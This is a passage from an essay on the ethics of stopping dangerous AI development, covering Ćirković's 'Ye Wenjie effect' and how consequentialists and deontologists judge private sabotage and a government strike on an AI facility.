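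Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that repression may create the people Bostrom fears. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. A novel is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible, and it would mean that harsh policing could increase the number of people it has to catch. Ćirković would prefer researchers to map future technologies so that they can find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. This would come late for AI, which many companies are already developing.

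### Where consequentialists and their opponents part

Consequentialists and their opponents can both reject sabotage by private groups. A consequentialist can point out that it would barely slow AI and might make laws harder to pass. An opponent can add that it would wrong the people it hurt, even if it worked. Both can also support obeying the law when acting alone would be risky. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, some consequentialists think the right rules are those that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, so a rule against acting alone could itself determine what is right. Others would treat such a rule as a guide that helps fallible people make fewer mistakes.

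Moral theories disagree when the numbers are no longer in doubt. A government might have excellent evidence that destroying one facility would kill 300 people living nearby and lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and it might have tried everything else. A consequentialist who judges each act by its results would say that the government must attack, even if the attack killed 30 million. A strict follower of Kant might still refuse if the plan used the people it killed as a means.

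Threshold deontologists would probably allow the attack that killed 300, but they have no agreed way to decide how many deaths would be too many. Many would also say that the government wronged the people it killed and owed something to their families, even if it was right to attack.
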